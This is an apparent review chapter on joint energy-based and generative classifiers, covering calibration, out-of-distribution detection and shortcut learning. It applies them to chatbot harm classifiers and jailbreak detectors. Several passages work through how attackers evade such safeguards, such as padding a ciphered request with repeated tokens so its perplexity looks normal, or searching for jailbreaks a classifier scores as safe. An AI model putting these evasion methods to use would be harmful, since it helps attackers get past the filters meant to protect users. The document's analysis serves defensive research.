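Guo and colleagues also found that increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well past the point that was best for accuracy. So a generative loss might improve calibration simply because it makes it harder for the model to overfit the labels.

He, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models*, suggest that a network with some model of p(x) can be more cautious on improbable inputs. They saw this pattern in film reviews. For one sarcastic review, a plain model gave the wrong sentiment a probability of 0.994. A jointly trained model gave it 0.655, and also gave the review a fairly high energy. They did not see the pattern on a question-answering dataset.

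The JEM formula does not guarantee such caution. The log-sum-exp (LSE) of the logits can be low while the gap between them is wide, as with the earlier logits (1, −3). On real images, the generative loss raises LSE, which pushes towards more confidence. At logits of (5, 1), for example, raising LSE moves the first logit up 0.982 for every 0.018 on the second, which widens the gap. Training lowers LSE on generated images, which pushes the other way, but this affects real images only through the shared weights.

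One of Grathwohl and colleagues' own results also counts against the cautious-network story. When they fed the CIFAR-10 networks random noise, the JEM's LSE separated noise from photographs perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. Its class confidence had an AUROC of 0.41, so it tended to be slightly more confident about noise than about photographs. The plain network's class confidence had an AUROC of 0.97. The JEM did not lower its confidence on noise even though its logits contained the information that the input was strange.

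### Repeating the image experiment

Sustek and colleagues could not get the original JEM to train, so they tested a closely related, stabilised version called ST-JEM. It keeps cross-entropy and adds a loss that compares images within a batch. For a photograph of a cat, the added loss trains the model to produce a higher "cat" logit than it does for the other photographs in the batch and for a few generated images.

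| Dataset | Experiment | ECE, plain | ECE, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Grathwohl and colleagues | 0.223 | 0.049 |
| CIFAR-100 | Sustek and colleagues | 0.226 | 0.116 |
| CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels | Sustek and colleagues | 0.514 | 0.192 |
| CIFAR-10 | Grathwohl and colleagues | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sustek and colleagues | 0.054 | 0.046 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yang and colleagues | 0.055 | 0.020 |
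| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | Sustek and colleagues | 0.183 | 0.143 |

A second laboratory also found a gain on CIFAR-100, though a smaller one. But Sustek and colleagues also trained a version without generated images, called RES-JEM. It can't produce pictures or estimate how probable a new image is, so it is generative only in a formal sense. Its ECE on CIFAR-100 was 0.076, better than ST-JEM's 0.116, and its accuracy was 76.7%, against 72.0% for their plain classifier. In other runs, ECE rose from 0.109 with two generated images per batch to 0.133 with eight and 0.144 with thirty-two. If learning the distribution of images restrained confidence, one would expect ECE to fall as generated images were added. The exception to RES-JEM's advantage was CIFAR-100 with 4,000 labels, where ST-JEM had the lower ECE (0.192 against 0.230).

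The CIFAR-10 rows mostly show how much the plain classifier's ECE varies between papers, from 0.027 to about 0.055. This difference is nearly as large as the best improvement in those rows, which SADA-JEM achieved with ten sampling steps. Yang and colleagues compare SADA-JEM with an ordinary classifier and with a JEM, for which they give an ECE of 0.042. SADA-JEM also uses sharpness-aware minimisation, and they give no ECE for a plain classifier trained with that optimiser, so the improvement may not come from the generative loss. More sampling steps made calibration slightly worse here too.

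### Tables and text

D'Hondt and colleagues measured calibration in their comparison of small networks on tables of records. On the 24 small tables, the plain network had an ECE of 0.146, the JEM trained with energy discrepancy (JEM-ED) 0.121 and the JEM trained with SGLD 0.077. On the five large tables, the SGLD version had the highest ECE, at 0.042, compared with 0.019 for the plain network and 0.015 for JEM-ED.

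Overfitting would explain this well. Each network trained for 2,000 updates on batches of 256 rows, or 512,000 rows in all. The small tables have at most 2,000 rows, of which 64% were for training, so each network went through its training rows at least 400 times, compared with about 8 to 65 times on the large tables. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, used early stopping, which the networks did not, and it had a lower ECE than either JEM on both groups of tables (0.056 and 0.010). The SGLD version's lower learning rate would by itself also slow the growth of the logits.

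The same study includes a network trained with energy discrepancy on rows and labels together, without a cross-entropy term. Comparing it with JEM-ED is cleaner because the two share a learning rate and most other settings. On small tables its ECE was 0.068, against 0.121 for JEM-ED, which is consistent with cross-entropy causing the poor calibration. However, it was also slightly less accurate, and on large tables JEM-ED was both more accurate and better calibrated.

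The text experiment is the closest of these to language models, although the networks it tests classify text rather than generate it. Tianxing He and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained network that turns text into numbers for a classifier to use, on eight tasks such as judging sentiment. SGLD can make small changes to pixels but not to words, so they hid about 40% of the words in each training text, had the small language model GPT-2 produce a new version, and trained the classifier to tell real texts from rewritten ones. For example, "absolutely and completely ridiculous" became "absolutely and completely hilarious". This is a form of noise contrastive estimation, which learns a density by separating data from artificial noise.

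Averaged over nine test sets, ECE fell from 0.102 to 0.063 when the energy was the LSE of the class logits, as in a JEM, and average performance hardly changed. (This ECE averages over every label's probability, so it isn't comparable with the image figures.) Longer training can't explain the gain, because training the plain model for longer made its ECE worse. Average ECE also fell, to 0.073, in a variant where the energy came from a separate output with no direct connection to the class logits. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the extra task's effect on the shared network rather than from the identity that lets a classifier be treated as an energy-based model.

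### The cheap alternative

Temperature scaling corrects a classifier's confidence after training. It divides all the logits by one positive number T before the softmax:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)[y] / T) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)[y′] / T)

With T = 2, the logits (5, 1) become (2.5, 0.5), and the top probability drops from 0.982 to 0.881. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too. The usual way to choose T is to maximise the likelihood of the correct labels on held-out data. Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling surprisingly effective on most datasets, even though it adjusts only one number, and *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) still treats it as the main baseline. It also avoids JEM's compute-intensive sampling.

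Grathwohl and colleagues point out that JEM, unlike methods of this kind, needs no additional data. This is an advantage when labels are scarce, because temperature scaling needs labelled examples that the network hasn't trained on. A network is right about nearly all of its training examples, so its high confidence looks justified on them. He and colleagues reduced average ECE only from 0.102 to 0.096 when they fitted T on the training set, but to 0.072 when they fitted it on a held-out half of the development set.

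Joint training has a lower average expected calibration error (ECE) than temperature scaling, at 0.063, but the whole advantage comes from one task, RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. On RTE, joint training had an ECE of 0.148 and temperature scaling 0.235. Over the other eight test sets, joint training averaged 0.053 and temperature scaling 0.051. The scaling-binning calibrator, a more flexible correction that used the same held-out data, averaged 0.052 over all nine. When a few labelled examples are available for calibration, joint training offers no clear gain over these methods, at least on text. The image papers compare their models with uncorrected classifiers, which makes the benefit look larger than it would in a comparison with temperature scaling.

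D'Hondt and colleagues' diffusion classifiers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.06 on small tables, far below the plain network's. But their method includes a temperature fitted on validation data, so it is easy to mistake the effect of the temperature for an effect of the training.

Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution. When they don't, a fixed T does not adjust. If the network produces the same logits on blurred photographs but gets more of them wrong, the corrected confidence is still 0.881. Minderer and colleagues describe a 2019 comparison of calibration methods that found the same pattern as the corrupted-image experiment mentioned earlier, with accuracy also falling. A joint model could do better in principle because p(x) can reflect the shift, but the noise result shows that its class confidence doesn't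 necessarily do so.

MNLI, another sentence-pair task that He and colleagues used, has a second test set with kinds of text absent from training. From the first set to the second, the plain model's ECE rose from 0.067 to 0.068 and the JEM-style model's from 0.032 to 0.044. Joint training was still ahead of the plain model, but by less. With temperature scaling, ECE rose from 0.024 to 0.026, though the held-out examples used to fit it may have included the new kinds of text. Accuracy barely changed for any of the three, so this is a weak test of calibration under a serious shift.

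### Setting a refusal threshold

Suppose a developer adds a classifier that estimates the probability p that a request is harmful, and the chatbot refuses when p exceeds a threshold. If p is calibrated, the developer can calculate the threshold from how bad each kind of error is. If answering a harmful request is three times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the chatbot should refuse when 3p > 1 − p, or p > 0.25.

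This table groups 1,000 requests, 127 of them harmful, by the classifier's raw score. The last column shows the result of histogram binning, a simple correction that replaces each score with the observed rate of harmful requests in its group.

| Requests | Harmful | Raw score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 7 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

With the raw scores, a threshold of 0.25 means refusing the requests in the lower two rows, which blocks 120 harmful requests but also 180 harmless ones. With the calibrated scores, the same threshold means refusing only those in the last row, which lowers the total penalty from 201 to 161.

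Calibration has not improved the classifier's ability to tell the requests apart. The developer could have got the same result with a threshold of 0.7 on the raw scores. In the middle group, 40 harmful requests share a score with 160 harmless ones, so no threshold can separate them. If the chatbot answers everything it doesn't refuse, the developer can have an attack success rate of 37% with 2% over-refusal, or 6% with 21%, both before and after calibration. Joint training could improve the ranking because it changes the network itself, but a lower ECE is not evidence that it has. On d'Hondt and colleagues' small tables, the SGLD version had roughly half the plain network's ECE, but its AUROC for telling the classes apart was 0.893, against 0.894 for the plain network.

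The threshold also depends on the mix of requests. If harmful requests become ten times rarer and nothing else changes, the middle group contains 4 harmful requests among 164, a true rate of 2.4%, but the classifier still outputs 20%.

Attackers deliberately change the mix of requests. Suppose someone finds ten jailbreaks that the classifier scores at 0.01 and adds them to the original 1,000 requests. The lowest group now has 17 harmful requests out of 710, or 2.4%. The ECE of the calibrated scores rises from 0 to just under 0.01, which would still be excellent in any of the experiments above. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, but that rises only to 0.014. All ten jailbreaks get through because the attacker searched for harmful requests that score 0.01, a score that was correct only as an average over the original group.

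## Whether joint training detects unfamiliar inputs

If a classifier gives a harmful request a 0.01 probability of being harmful, any sensible threshold on that probability will let the request through. A joint model also estimates how probable the input itself is, so it might still flag the request as unfamiliar. Grathwohl and colleagues tested this idea on images, and their results are the usual evidence that joint training helps detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

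### Three scores from one network

They took three scores from the joint energy-based model (JEM), each of which should be higher for familiar images.

- **Density**, log p(x), which ranks images in the same order as the log-sum-exp (LSE) of their logits.
- **Highest class probability**, max p(y|x), the standard baseline for ordinary classifiers.
- **Gradient norm**, −‖∂ log p(x)/∂x‖. This measures how quickly the log density changes when the pixels change slightly, with a minus sign so that flat regions score highest. It doesn't depend on the unknown constant Z.

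Every model in the table below was trained on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images are house numbers (SVHN), blends of CIFAR-10 images, photographs from CIFAR-100 and celebrity faces (CelebA). Glow is the invertible network from the earlier comparison of hybrids, and IGEBM is an older energy-based image model.

| Score | Model | SVHN | Blends | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Glow, no labels | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
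| Density | Glow, with labels | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Density | IGEBM | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Density | JEM | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Class probability | Wide-ResNet | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Class probability | Glow, with labels | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Class probability | IGEBM | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Class probability | JEM | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
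| Gradient norm | Glow, no labels | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Gradient norm | Glow, with labels | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Gradient norm | IGEBM | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Gradient norm | JEM | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

On house numbers, JEM's density has an AUROC of 0.67 and Glow's has 0.05. Glow is a very weak baseline for judging joint training. Its AUROC of 0.05 means that it gives a random house number a higher density than a random CIFAR-10 photograph 95% of the time. The plain Wide-ResNet, which had no generative training, scores 0.93 on the same images using its class probability. It beats JEM's density on three of the four test sets, all but the celebrity faces.

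A fairer comparison uses the class probabilities of both networks. With these, JEM's average detection score over the four test sets is 0.83 and the plain network's is 0.79. The whole gain comes from the faces test set. On the other three, the plain network is slightly ahead, at 0.85 against 0.84.

Picking JEM's best score for each test set would overstate its performance, because someone who deploys a detector doesn't know what kind of strange input will arrive. Density is JEM's better score on random noise, as the calibration results showed. On blank images, where every pixel has the same value, class probability is better, at 0.84 against 0.51 for density. The plain network's class probability reaches 0.99. Because all the blank images are identical, the 0.51 means that JEM gives a blank image about the same density as the median photograph.

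### Why a strange image can have a high density

Some generative models, including Glow, assign higher density to unfamiliar images than to new images of the kind they were trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) measured density in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so lower means more probable. Their Glow model, trained on CIFAR-10, averaged 3.464 on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 on images of house numbers. Over 3,072 pixel values, the difference is about 3,300 bits, which corresponds to a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher for the house numbers.

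The same effect appeared with two other kinds of generative model and with other pairs of datasets. For instance, a model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing. The effect isn't symmetric, since a model trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10 images. It was also present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it.

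For a restricted type of flow, Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the gap by the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density. The role of variance is easy to see with a single number. Suppose a model learns a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which describes its training data perfectly. New data arrive with the same mean but a standard deviation s. Their average log density under the model is

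−0.92 − s²/2

Under a standard normal model, the average log density is −1.42 for data like the training set (standard deviation s = 1) and −0.95 for data with the same mean but s = 0.25. The new data score higher because they cluster near the peak. Over 3,072 independent values, the gap in total log density is about 1,440. Better training cannot fix this, because the model already matches the training distribution.

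Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a different rule based on the **typical set**, the region where almost all of a model's samples fall. The 3,072-dimensional version of the same normal distribution has its highest density at the centre, which is a plain grey image if the distribution describes images. Almost all samples lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 from the centre, because there is far more volume at that distance. The model therefore almost never produces a grey image, even though the density at the centre is e¹⁵³⁶ times higher than where the samples lie.

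An input can therefore be suspicious because it is too probable. The typicality test takes a batch of inputs and computes

ε = | average of −log p(x) over the batch − average of −log p(x) over the training set |

The test flags a batch if its ε is larger than for 99% of batches drawn from held-out familiar data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of house-number batches of size two and all batches of size ten, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. This improves on density alone, but the test needs several inputs from the same source. It also fails when the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. For a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR images had a smaller ε than new faces did, so no threshold could have worked.

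Grathwohl and colleagues proposed JEM's gradient norm as a way to capture typicality for a single image. They reasoned that a high-density image outside the typical set should sit on a narrow peak, where the density changes rapidly. The normal distribution is a counterexample. The gradient of its log density is −x, so the norm is 0 at the grey image and about 55 in the typical set, and the score would rank the grey image as the most familiar. IGEBM seems to have this problem in practice, since its gradient norm has an AUROC of 0.0 on blank images. JEM's gradient norm still beat its density on all four main test sets, so it carries useful information, but typicality doesn't convincingly explain why.

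### Labels or the generative loss?

Either JEM's training on labels or its more flexible density model could explain why its density scores are better than Glow's. Grathwohl and colleagues suggested that labels helped, although adding them to Glow changed almost nothing. *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) tested the two factors separately.

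They trained energy-based models with three methods. The first used SGLD, the sampler from JEM, with 100 steps per update because training always diverged with 20. The second, sliced score matching, fits the gradient of the log density and needs no samples. The third, VERA, trains a second network to supply samples. With each method they trained a model on images alone, a joint model with an added cross-entropy loss, and a model on the internal features of an already trained classifier. They always used the density to detect unfamiliar inputs.

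The table gives average precision, a metric related to AUROC. Random guessing scores 50 when familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally common. The figures are means over five sets of unfamiliar images for CIFAR-10 and three for FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing.

| What the density model learned from | CIFAR-10: SGLD | Score matching | VERA | FashionMNIST: SGLD | Score matching | VERA |
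|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images alone | 57.1 | 51.8 | 56.2 | 53.0 | 61.4 | 74.0 |
| Images and labels jointly | 48.9 | 55.7 | 56.1 | 91.8 | 92.6 | 98.8 |
| Features of a trained classifier | 84.1 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 90.5 | 96.6 | 84.6 |

For comparison, the LSE of a plain classifier scored 55.8 on CIFAR-10 and 67.5 on FashionMNIST, and a normalizing flow scored 55.6 and 68.3. On FashionMNIST, joint training did far better than either labels or density modelling alone, which is the best evidence here that the combination can help. On CIFAR-10, none of the joint models clearly beat the plain classifier, and the one trained with JEM's own sampler was worse than both the plain classifier and the same model trained without labels.

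Fitting the density model to the features of an already trained classifier worked much better on CIFAR-10. The generative loss never changes the classifier in this setup, so the result supports using labels to find meaningful features but gives no reason to train one network on both losses at once.

Another experiment suggests that labels make a model's densities depend less on low-level texture, such as smoothness. Elflein and colleagues generated images of random noise and smoothed them to different degrees. Models trained without labels gave smoother images higher densities, but a model trained with labels did not. Narrowing the network's internal layers, so that it had to discard some detail, also improved the detection of unfamiliar photographs.

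Adding labels through joint training made the models about 12% worse on average at detecting artificial inputs such as noise and blank images. When cross-entropy had a large weight, the density kept rising as inputs moved away from the training data. This can happen because the logits of such networks tend to grow with distance from the data, which makes LSE grow too.

The networks were small, and the results varied a lot between runs. With the SGLD sampler and no labels, the score on house numbers was 60.7 with a standard deviation of 24.6. Elflein and colleagues also used some unfamiliar images to choose which version of each model to keep, an advantage that a deployed detector wouldn't have.

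### A recent joint model

Yin and colleagues' dual adversarial training allows a cleaner comparison because it adds a generative stage to an adversarially trained classifier. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images, here house numbers, from the highest class probability, before and after that stage.

| Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.963 | 0.961 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.870 | 0.827 |
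| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 0.924 | 0.881 |

The generative stage greatly improved the pictures these networks could produce, but it didn't improve detection and twice made it worse. Yin and colleagues conclude that it mainly benefits generation. The best detector on CIFAR-10 was RATIO, which scored 0.984. RATIO also trains on unrelated photographs, but it uses them to teach the network to give every class the same probability on such inputs. On CIFAR-10, training directly for this behaviour worked better than relying on a model of images to produce it. On CIFAR-100, RATIO scored 0.844 and was no longer the best detector.

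Density and class probability again did better on different inputs. For the joint CIFAR-10 model, density scored higher on noise (0.9995 versus 0.892), and class probability scored higher on house numbers (0.961 versus 0.801).

Yin and colleagues also altered the unfamiliar images slightly to make them look familiar to the detector, which is closer to what someone attacking a language model does. The original JEM's AUROC on house numbers fell from 0.893 to 0.073, far below chance. Their own CIFAR-10 model fell only to 0.833, but the classifier without the generative stage scored 0.831, so the robustness came from adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, the generative stage did help, raising the AUROC under attack from 0.486 to 0.582.

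High detection scores for newer energy-based models also require careful interpretation. *Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection* (2026) reports AUROCs above 96% for a model of handwritten digits, but these are the best values reached during training. The method also pairs its energy model with an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs images) instead of a classifier.

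### A change of style and a change of meaning

Researchers have tested JEMs almost exclusively on images, as d'Hondt and colleagues noted in November 2026. The most useful evidence on text comes from comparing a density model and a classifier as separate detectors. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) divide a text's features into **semantic features**, which depend on the label (such as "beautifully" when classifying reviews as good or bad), and **background features**, which don't (such as "movie" or "book"). A text can be unfamiliar because either group has changed.

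If s stands for the semantic features and b for the background, and the two are independent, Bayes' rule gives

p(y|x) ∝ p(s|y) · p(b) · p(y) ∝ p(s|y) · p(y)

The background b has the same probability under every label, so it cancels out of p(y | x), and an ideal classifier can't detect a change in it. The density p(x) = p(s) · p(b), where s is the meaningful content, does respond to such a change. But it also changes with every irrelevant variation in the background, which can hide a change in meaning.

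Arora and colleagues tested this with two pretrained networks of similar size. They fine-tuned RoBERTa as a classifier and recorded its highest class probability. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on the same texts and recorded its **perplexity**, which is the exponential of the average −log p per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens.

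| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | What changed | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics | 36 other topics | meaning | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Four types of encyclopedia entry | ten other types | meaning | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Short film reviews | business reviews | style | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Film reviews | the same, edited to reverse the verdict | meaning | 0.54 | 0.64 |
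| Sentence pairs | pairs with a phrase repeated five times | style | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Sentence pairs | pairs altered with antonyms | meaning | 0.05 | 0.55 |

Perplexity detected unfamiliar inputs better than class probability on 11 of the 12 ordinary changes of style, but worse on both changes of topic. Some of the classifier's apparent failures are harmless. The classifier trained on short film reviews labelled 94.4% of the business reviews correctly, slightly more than for new film reviews, so its confidence was justified.

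The last three rows come from tests that researchers designed to mislead classifiers, and both detectors did badly on most of them. Perplexity is particularly unreliable on repetitive text. Once a phrase has appeared a few times, a language model easily predicts the next repeat, so the whole text looks more probable than normal writing. Arora and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this.

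### Novelty and harm in prompts

A safety classifier labels requests as harmful or harmless, so what the user wants is the semantic part of a request, and the role-play, tense or cipher around it is background. Most jailbreaks change the background and keep the meaning. This would not affect an ideal harm classifier, but one that had learned to treat short, blunt phrasing as a sign of harm would mistake a background feature for a semantic one. It would then be confidently wrong, as RoBERTa was on many of the misleading tests.

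A density model could notice the unusual wrapping. But if wrapping really were independent of harm, then

p(harmful | unusual wrapping) = p(harmful)

and noticing it would reveal nothing about harm. Novelty is only useful to the extent that attackers use odd wrappings more than other people do. They probably do: *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) cites evidence that malicious prompts often have unusual perplexity. Even so, people also send ciphers as puzzles, ask for role-play because they enjoy it, and paste in computer logs that look nothing like prose.

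The four jailbreaks that Wang and colleagues tried would differ a lot in how strange they look. A cipher is easy to notice, but a request in the past tense is ordinary English, and so is a well-written argument for why the user needs the information. Persuasion was the most successful of the four, and a density model would be unlikely to flag it. Well-known role-play prompts may become more familiar over time, as people copy them onto websites that later supply training text.

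Joint training isn't necessary to get a density for prompts, because any pretrained language model can compute a perplexity. The difficulty is that an attacker can adjust it. Suppose a ciphered request has 50 tokens with an average −log p of 8, where ordinary prompts average 3. The attacker adds 86 tokens of a repeated phrase, at 0.1 each. The new average is

(50 × 8 + 86 × 0.1) / 136 ≈ 3.0

which is exactly ordinary. A typicality test that flags prompts for being too predictable would miss this one as well. Scoring short stretches of the prompt separately would still expose the cipher, at the price of more false alarms on any prompt with one odd passage.

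Some jailbreak detectors look for a narrower kind of unfamiliarity. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) separates a model's internal representation of a prompt's goal from that of its framing, and flags framings that are anomalous compared with those of benign prompts. Its detector, FrameShield, performed nearly as well on harmful goals absent from its calibration data as on familiar ones. However, that test varies the attacker's goal, and new framings are harder for refusal training to handle. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) is better suited to that case because it trains a detector on all types of jailbreak but one and tests it on the type left out. The question of whether detection extends to new types of jailbreak also applies to probes on a model's activations, since *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) drew its training and test jailbreaks from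 related collections.

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, use a score closer to the highest class probability. They put an instruction to answer affirmatively before the prompt and measure how confident the model is in the first token of its response. This confidence differs between jailbreaks and benign prompts, and the check needs almost no extra computation. The score comes from answer generation, p(response | prompt), and does not estimate how probable the prompt is.

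The drawbacks of acting on an input's novelty depend heavily on how rare attacks are. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are jailbreaks: 40 in strange formats and 60 in fluent English. A detector flags 90% of the strange jailbreaks but only 2% of the fluent ones, the same rate as for harmless prompts, because fluent jailbreaks look ordinary.

| Prompts | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
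| Harmless | 99,900 | 1,998 |
| Strange jailbreaks | 40 | 36 |
| Fluent jailbreaks | 60 | 1 |

Refusing everything flagged would stop 37 jailbreaks and turn away 1,998 harmless users, so about 98% of the refusals would be mistakes. The same people would also be wrongly refused repeatedly, such as speakers of languages that are rare in the training data. Testing the prompts from one account together could help, as larger batches helped the typicality test, because attackers often try many versions of a request. The developer could also send flagged prompts to a slower check that judges harm directly. That would avoid most wrongful refusals, but 59 of the 60 fluent jailbreaks would never reach the check because they aren't flagged.

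## How generatively trained classifiers hold up under distribution shift and attack

A check that judges harm directly doesn't mistake unusual prompts for dangerous ones, but it can still learn the wrong cue, such as blunt wording. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The model relies on a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't define it, so it fails on inputs where that correlation doesn't hold. Generative classifiers, which pick the label that makes the input most probable, might avoid this because they have to model the whole input.

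### Why a classifier stops at the shortcut

Suppose a training set has 1,000 requests. In 990 of them, the harmful requests are blunt and the harmless ones aren't. The other ten are harmful but polite. A discriminative model soon learns that blunt requests are harmful and gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on the 990. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is proportional to 1 − p(correct label), so each of these examples now produces about a hundredth of the gradient it would if the model were completely wrong. The ten polite requests still produce large gradients, but the model can fit them by memorising their details, so it never has to learn what makes a request harmful.

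A generative classifier has to predict every word of each request given the label. Knowing that harmful requests are blunt helps it predict some of the words, but the loss stays high until the model also learns what people who make such requests ask for. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) compared the gradients of discriminative and generative classifiers on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not toxic. The discriminative model's gradients quickly vanished on comments where a shortcut works. Its gradients on a minority group, toxic comments about Black people, started high but eventually decayed too. The generative classifier's gradients were similar for both groups and grew slightly during training.

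### Five tests of distribution shift

For images, Li and colleagues used the same kind of diffusion classifier that d'Hondt and colleagues applied to tables. For text they trained a small language model with a special token for the label at the start of each comment. To classify a new comment, it computes the probability of the whole comment after each label token,

log p(x|y) = Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, y)

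and picks the label with the higher total. All the classifiers started from random weights, and the researchers used no knowledge of the coming shift to tune them.

In Waterbirds, the classifier must tell water birds from land birds, and the background usually indicates which kind it is. In CelebA, it must tell whether a celebrity is blond, and the training set has very few blond men. For these two datasets and CivilComments, the "shifted" columns below give accuracy on the worst-scoring group. For Camelyon, they give accuracy on tissue slides from a hospital absent from training. For FMoW, they give accuracy in the worst-scoring region on satellite images from a different period. The middle column gives the best result from any discriminative method, including three designed to counter shortcuts.

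| Benchmark | Standard, familiar | Standard, shifted | Best discriminative, shifted | Generative, familiar | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

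The generative classifiers are the most accurate under distribution shift on all five benchmarks, but the size of their lead varies widely. On CelebA, the generative classifier leads a class-balanced classifier by half a point under shift, and is less accurate on photographs like those in the training data (91.2% against 94.1%). On CivilComments, the only text benchmark, it is eight points more accurate than a standard classifier on the worst group but almost eleven points less accurate on ordinary comments, so it might not suit a moderator who mostly sees ordinary comments.

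The diffusion models are also much larger than the image classifiers, with 395 million parameters against 26 million for the smallest classifier. Li and colleagues trained larger discriminative networks and found that this barely helped, so size probably doesn't explain the gap. On Waterbirds, a pretrained component that compresses the images explains some of the gap. Replacing it with a simple compression fitted only to the training images lowered worst-group accuracy from 79.4% to 61.7%, which is still far above the discriminative methods. On Camelyon, the same replacement improved the result.

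Li and colleagues ran another experiment, on CivilComments, that comes close to testing joint training itself. They moved the label token from the start of the text to the end, so the network learns to predict the comment, p(x), and then the label given the comment, p(y|x). The joint energy-based model (JEM) uses the same split.

| What the network learns | Familiar | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| p(y\|x) | 91.4% | 35.7% |
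| p(x) and p(y\|x) | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| p(x\|y) | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Adding p(x) made no difference. The network had to model the whole comment, but it didn't have to use what it had learned to predict the label. A classifier trained on p(x|y) has no separate label prediction that could rely on a shortcut, because its decision is a sum of its word predictions. The 26-point gap somewhat exaggerates the benefit, since the standard classifier in the first table, which has a different architecture, reached 53.3%.

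A chatbot that gives a safety verdict after reading a prompt resembles the middle row, because it learned to model text in pre-training and predicts the verdict separately. The experiment shows that modelling the input and labelling it correctly can be nearly independent skills within one network. However, a network of 42 million parameters trained only on comments is a poor guide to what a large pretrained model would do.

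### The classifier trusts whatever is most consistent

Learning every feature doesn't determine which ones the classifier will rely on. Li and colleagues studied this by comparing logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier that fits a bell curve to each class. Their artificial data have a core feature, which is the label (+1 or −1) plus noise with standard deviation σ, and a shortcut feature, which agrees with the label 90% of the time. The data also include about a thousand features of pure noise.

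With unlimited data and features that are independent within each class, the generative classifier's weight for each feature is the difference between the class means divided by the within-class variance. For σ = 0.15, the core feature gets a weight of 2 / 0.15² = 88.9. If the shortcut takes the values +1 and −1, its class means are 0.8 and −0.8 and its variance is 0.36, so it gets a weight of 1.6 / 0.36 = 4.4. The shortcut therefore hardly affects the result, and the classifier is almost never wrong, even on examples where the shortcut indicates the wrong class.

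With σ = 0.6, the core feature's weight drops to 2 / 0.6² = 5.6, close to the shortcut's 4.4, and the classifier gets about 37% of those examples wrong. Li and colleagues found the same reversal in their simulations. At σ = 0.15, the generative classifier put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 training examples, but at σ = 0.6 it was less accurate than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data.

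Generative classifiers rely most on consistent features, which helps only if the true signal is more consistent than the shortcut. In refusal data, it may not be. A user's intent can be hard to infer from a short request, while nearly every harmful example may be bluntly worded. A generative classifier trained on such data would rely on the wording too.

### Small changes chosen to cause errors

Distribution shifts happen by accident, whereas attackers search for inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Li and colleagues tested only shifts, and they cite earlier findings that robustness to attacks does not carry over to shifts.

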